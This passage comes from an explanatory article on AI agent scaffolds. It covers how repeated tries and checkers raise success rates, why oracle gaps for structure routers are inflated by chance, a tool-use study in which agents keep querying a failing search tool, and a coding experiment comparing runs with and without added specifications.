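The same arithmetic applies to whole tasks. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, and a reliable checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, the chance of success in k tries is

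1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model with a 5% chance of solving a task will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. More tries don't help if the chance is 0%. Even a long run of failures can't show that the chance is zero, because it could also be very small.

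Mathematics has an unusually reliable checker in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but credit is disputed. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about related progress hours earlier.

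A model that scores 5% on a benchmark may solve one task in twenty every time and have no chance on the others, rather than having a 5% chance on every task. In that case, 50 tries at each task still give a score of 5%. GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer to the question about knots all six times, which suggests that it had little or no chance of getting it right. Taking the most common answer would not have helped.

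Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and that the scaffold returns the first answer it accepts. That answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 5% and f = 2%, 72% of accepted answers are correct. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers instead, that share falls to 34%, and allowing more tries doesn't raise it. Harder tasks need stricter checkers, because when p is 1% and the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, the share is again 34%.

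Even without an outside checker, a model can improve its results somewhat by comparing its own attempts. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write mathematical proofs, uses a scaffold in which it writes a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random groups of them into new ones, and finally chooses between pairs. Gai and colleagues cite a rise from 40.0% to 56.9% on a set of olympiad problems, using about 22 times as many tokens. When they tested the model with a simpler scaffold, 40 calls gave a clear gain but 5 to 7 did not. They excluded problems the model almost never solved alone, because the scaffold would have had mostly wrong proofs to merge.

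## Can the right structure be chosen for each task?

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, no structure suited every task. An agent might therefore do better if it read each task and then picked a structure, rather than always using the same one. Zhou and colleagues built a small program, called a router, to predict which structure will suit a task.

### The oracle gap

To estimate how much a perfect router could gain, Zhou and colleagues scored a hypothetical oracle that knows every result in advance. It solves a task if any of the five structures other than direct prompting solved it. For GPT-5, the oracle reached 74.1%, compared with 61.8% for the best fixed structure. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 55.7% and 31.7%. They report an average gap of 17.1 percentage points over four models, but the four gaps they list (12.4, 19.1, 21.6 and 24.1) average 19.3.

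This overstates the gain from choosing the right structure, because each structure ran only once on each task and the oracle score includes every lucky success. Suppose an agent always uses the same structure, 30% of the tasks are coin flips for it, and it gets the same result every time on the rest. On average, one run solves half of the coin-flip tasks, or 15% of all tasks. Over five runs, the chance of solving a coin-flip task at least once is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, so these tasks add 29.1 pp to the oracle score. The oracle score is therefore about 14 pp higher than the average score for one run, even though there was only one structure to choose.

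More generally, if a share s of the tasks each succeed with probability p, five unchanged runs produce a gap of

gap from chance = s × (1 − (1 − p)⁵ − p)

A task that the agent solves 20% of the time adds as much to this gap as a coin flip does.

If 30% of tasks are coin flips, a rerun would change 15% of outcomes. That is close to the 13% that *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports for difficult coding tasks, but outcomes on short questions vary less. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on 294 questions at temperature zero, and 5.37% of the outcomes changed. If those changes came from coin-flip tasks, chance would produce a gap of only 5 pp. Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks include both short questions and long tasks with tools, so chance could plausibly account for 5 to 14 pp of their gap.

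Zhou and colleagues argue that the variation is "not noise but genuine complementarity", partly because different structures solved different tasks. They measured overlap by dividing the number of tasks that both structures solved by the number that at least one solved. The highest overlap for any pair was 0.61, between chain-of-thought prompting and reflection. But two runs of the same structure can also solve different tasks. If an agent always solves 30% of tasks, has a 50% chance of solving each task in another 30%, and never solves the rest, two runs would have an overlap of about 0.71.

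### What reruns would show

The simplest check would be to run one structure five times on the same 761 tasks and calculate its oracle gap, which would be due entirely to chance. A more informative test would be to run every structure at least twice, pick the best structure for each task from one run, and score that choice on another. A lucky success in the first run would then raise the score only if the luck repeated in the second.

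*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) applied both ideas to five copies of a small vision-language model, trained identically except for the random seed. Each copy answered 240 geometry problems 16 times. A problem counted as covered if a copy got it right at least 10% of the time. The oracle appeared to cover 11.3 points more than the best copy. Shuffling each problem's outcomes among the copies removes any real specialisation, but the average gap was still 9.6 points after shuffling. Picking copies using half of the answers and scoring them on the other half reduced the gap to 2.0 points.

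Real differences can survive such a test. In *VidRouteBench* (2026), which concerns choosing a model and settings for generating a video, 47% of the gap remained when the choice and the score came from different runs. In *The Routing Plateau*, a study of routers that choose between language models, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced single answers with the majority result of ten, and about 93% of the gap remained. Different models probably have more stable strengths than one model under different prompts, so neither figure applies to Zhou and colleagues' structures. Those structures would have to be rerun to measure how much of their gap is real.

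A router may be unable to exploit even a real oracle gap, because it has to choose a structure before any answers are available. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that an oracle gap does not show that any rule could identify the right choice in advance.

### How the learned router works

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate router for each model, using the results they already had:

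1. They labelled each task with the structure that solved it using the fewest tokens. Tasks that no structure solved got no label.
2. They put 70% of the tasks (532) in a training set and held back 30% (229) for testing, with the same mix of benchmarks in both.
3. They converted the text of each task into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers. The best router also received 22 simpler features, such as the length of the text and the benchmark it came from.
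4. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the label from these numbers.
5. For each test task, the router picked one of the six structures, including direct prompting, and the score counted whether that structure had solved the task. Tasks that no structure could solve counted as failures.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved. The router with simple features only is the better of two versions and uses a small neural network.

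| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 60.3 | 55.5 | 49.8 | 24.9 | 47.6 |
| Best fixed structure | 62.4 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 32.8 | 50.3 |
| Router, simple features only | 62.4 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 37.1 | 52.1 |
| Router, embedding only | 64.2 | 61.9 | 53.3 | 32.3 | 52.9 |
| Router, both | 64.2 | 61.0 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Oracle | 72.9 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 68.9 |

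The best router averaged 53.1%, 2.8 pp more than the best fixed structure and 5.5 pp more than direct prompting. On 229 tasks, 2.8 pp is about six tasks per model. Zhou and colleagues say that the router recovers on average 26% of the gap between direct prompting and the oracle, but it recovers 15% of the gap between the best fixed structure and the oracle.

The router may have learned, in large part, to recognize which benchmark a task came from. The simple features, which include the benchmark's name, reach 52.1% without the embedding. For Qwen3-30B, they beat both routers that use the embedding. An embedding can also reveal the benchmark, since programming problems and trivia questions are worded very differently. In the full results, using the best of the five structures for each benchmark would gain about 7 pp over the best fixed structure, more than a third of the average oracle gap.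 The 7 pp figure is somewhat inflated because the structures are picked and scored on the same runs.

Lee found a similar pattern when choosing between models. When an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right in both runs, routing could help on 29 of the 294 questions. A fixed table that assigned one model to each of seven task types achieved this gain on 21 of the 29, and splitting the types by language added two more. Lee fitted and tested the table on the same questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones. But a developer can write such a table without training a router.

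More elaborate routers may not help much either. Lu and colleagues compared 21 ways of routing between models. The best performed almost equally well, and they scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle on five benchmarks. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further tuning added 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt as well as the question.

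Zhou and colleagues' router sent 47% to 73% of tasks to direct prompting, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that stronger models need less structure. However, the labels favour the successful structure that used the least compute. Direct prompting usually uses the least, so most tasks solved by direct prompting carry its label. A model that solves more tasks this way will automatically have more of these labels.

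The router's clearer benefit is lower token use. With GPT-5, it used about 7,000 tokens per task, half as many as the tool-use loop, and solved at least as many tasks. A developer who wants to spend less could find it worthwhile even if its small lead in accuracy is due to chance.

### Letting the model choose

A capable model might not need a trained router. Zhou and colleagues also described the structures to each model and asked it to pick one for each task without training, and no model ever picked reflection.

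Qwen3-Max chose the tool-use loop for 42% of tasks and ReCode for another 22%, even when it could have answered from its own knowledge. It solved 42.4% of tasks, compared with 49.8% with direct prompting. Qwen3-30B chose the loop for 48% of tasks and solved 27.5%, slightly more than its 24.9% with direct prompting but less than the 32.8% it solved with its best fixed structure. Of the two Qwen models, only Qwen3-Max fell well below its direct baseline in the results table, although the paper's text reports that both did.

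The results for GPT-5 contradict each other. According to the text, GPT-5 solved 67.1% of tasks when it chose for itself, which "still trails the learned router", but the router's score for GPT-5 was lower, at 64.2%. The results table instead lists 60.3%, the same as GPT-5's score with direct prompting. That fits a figure caption, according to which GPT-5 chose direct prompting every time, but in another table it did so for only 65% of tasks. Depending on which score is right, choosing for itself either helped GPT-5 more than the trained router did or did not help at all.

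### Deciding when to stop

A tool-use loop lets the model choose each step as it goes, which could in principle make a separate choice of structure unnecessary, but only if the model acts on what it has learned.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this with a search tool that they could make fail, so that it returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. The agents could take up to eight actions to answer each question. When asked, all the models whose judgments the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one correctly by itself. When the scaffold made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

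Giving the agents more instructions or information did not reliably fix this. When the prompt stated the limit on actions, the smaller models waited until the last action to answer. Doubling the limit roughly doubled their searches on a failing tool without improving their answers. Most models also ignored or only partly followed a written rule to stop after five useless results. When the scaffold enforced the same rule, every model did better on the failing tool, and Haiku's average success across working and failing tools rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

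Here a preset helps because the model judges the evidence well but does not act on its judgment. The preset may become less necessary, since Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop searching partly on the evidence without being told to, though no other agent did. The failures were artificial, and the questions came from HotpotQA, so models could answer many of them from memory once they stopped searching.

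### Ten runs with and without added structure

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by running the model several times on a real task before adding anything. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Naresh Jain (2026) had coding agents build a small web service for finding products, ten times in each condition. One group got a detailed description of the service. The other also got formal specifications of its interfaces, worked examples and tools for testing their code as they worked. Each service had to pass 178 acceptance tests that the agents never saw.

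| Model | Added structure | Runs that passed | Average tokens | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | 1.08 million | 6 min 51 s | $0.406 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | 11.33 million | 19 min 53 s | $2.679 |

GPT-6 Sol passed every time with or without the extra structure, so the structure used 10.5 times as many tokens with no benefit that the tests could detect. Both groups worked in Codex, so the result is about adding structure to a scaffold that already works.

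The cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed 3 of 10 runs without the added structure and all 10 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.003 by Fisher's exact test). With the structure, Luna cost $0.273 per run, a third less than GPT-6 Sol without it. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a post on a blog written by an AI agent, even Luna's rejected services passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. Typical faults were a wrong response code after a timeout and a misnamed setting. Luna could do the work but sometimes got details wrong, and the specifications and tests caught those errors.

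Jain tested one service with an unusually detailed description and set the models to low reasoning effort. The agents received the specifications and the testing tools together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. GPT-6 Sol passed all ten of its runs, but its real failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

The practical rule is to measure how much a model's results vary without added structure before adding any. If the model passes every run, more structure can only raise the cost, and a final test is enough to catch a rare failure. If it passes some runs, the developer can learn from the failed ones what to fix. A developer who already has a reliable final test can also rerun the model until it passes. At Luna's success rate, that takes 3.3 attempts on average, which would be cheaper than the added structure if a run without it costs less than about 8 cents.

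A model that fails every run also shows no variation, but it may still need help, as GPT-5 did on the *Magda M.* question. The developer should check whether the model lacks a fact or a tool before concluding that the task is too hard.
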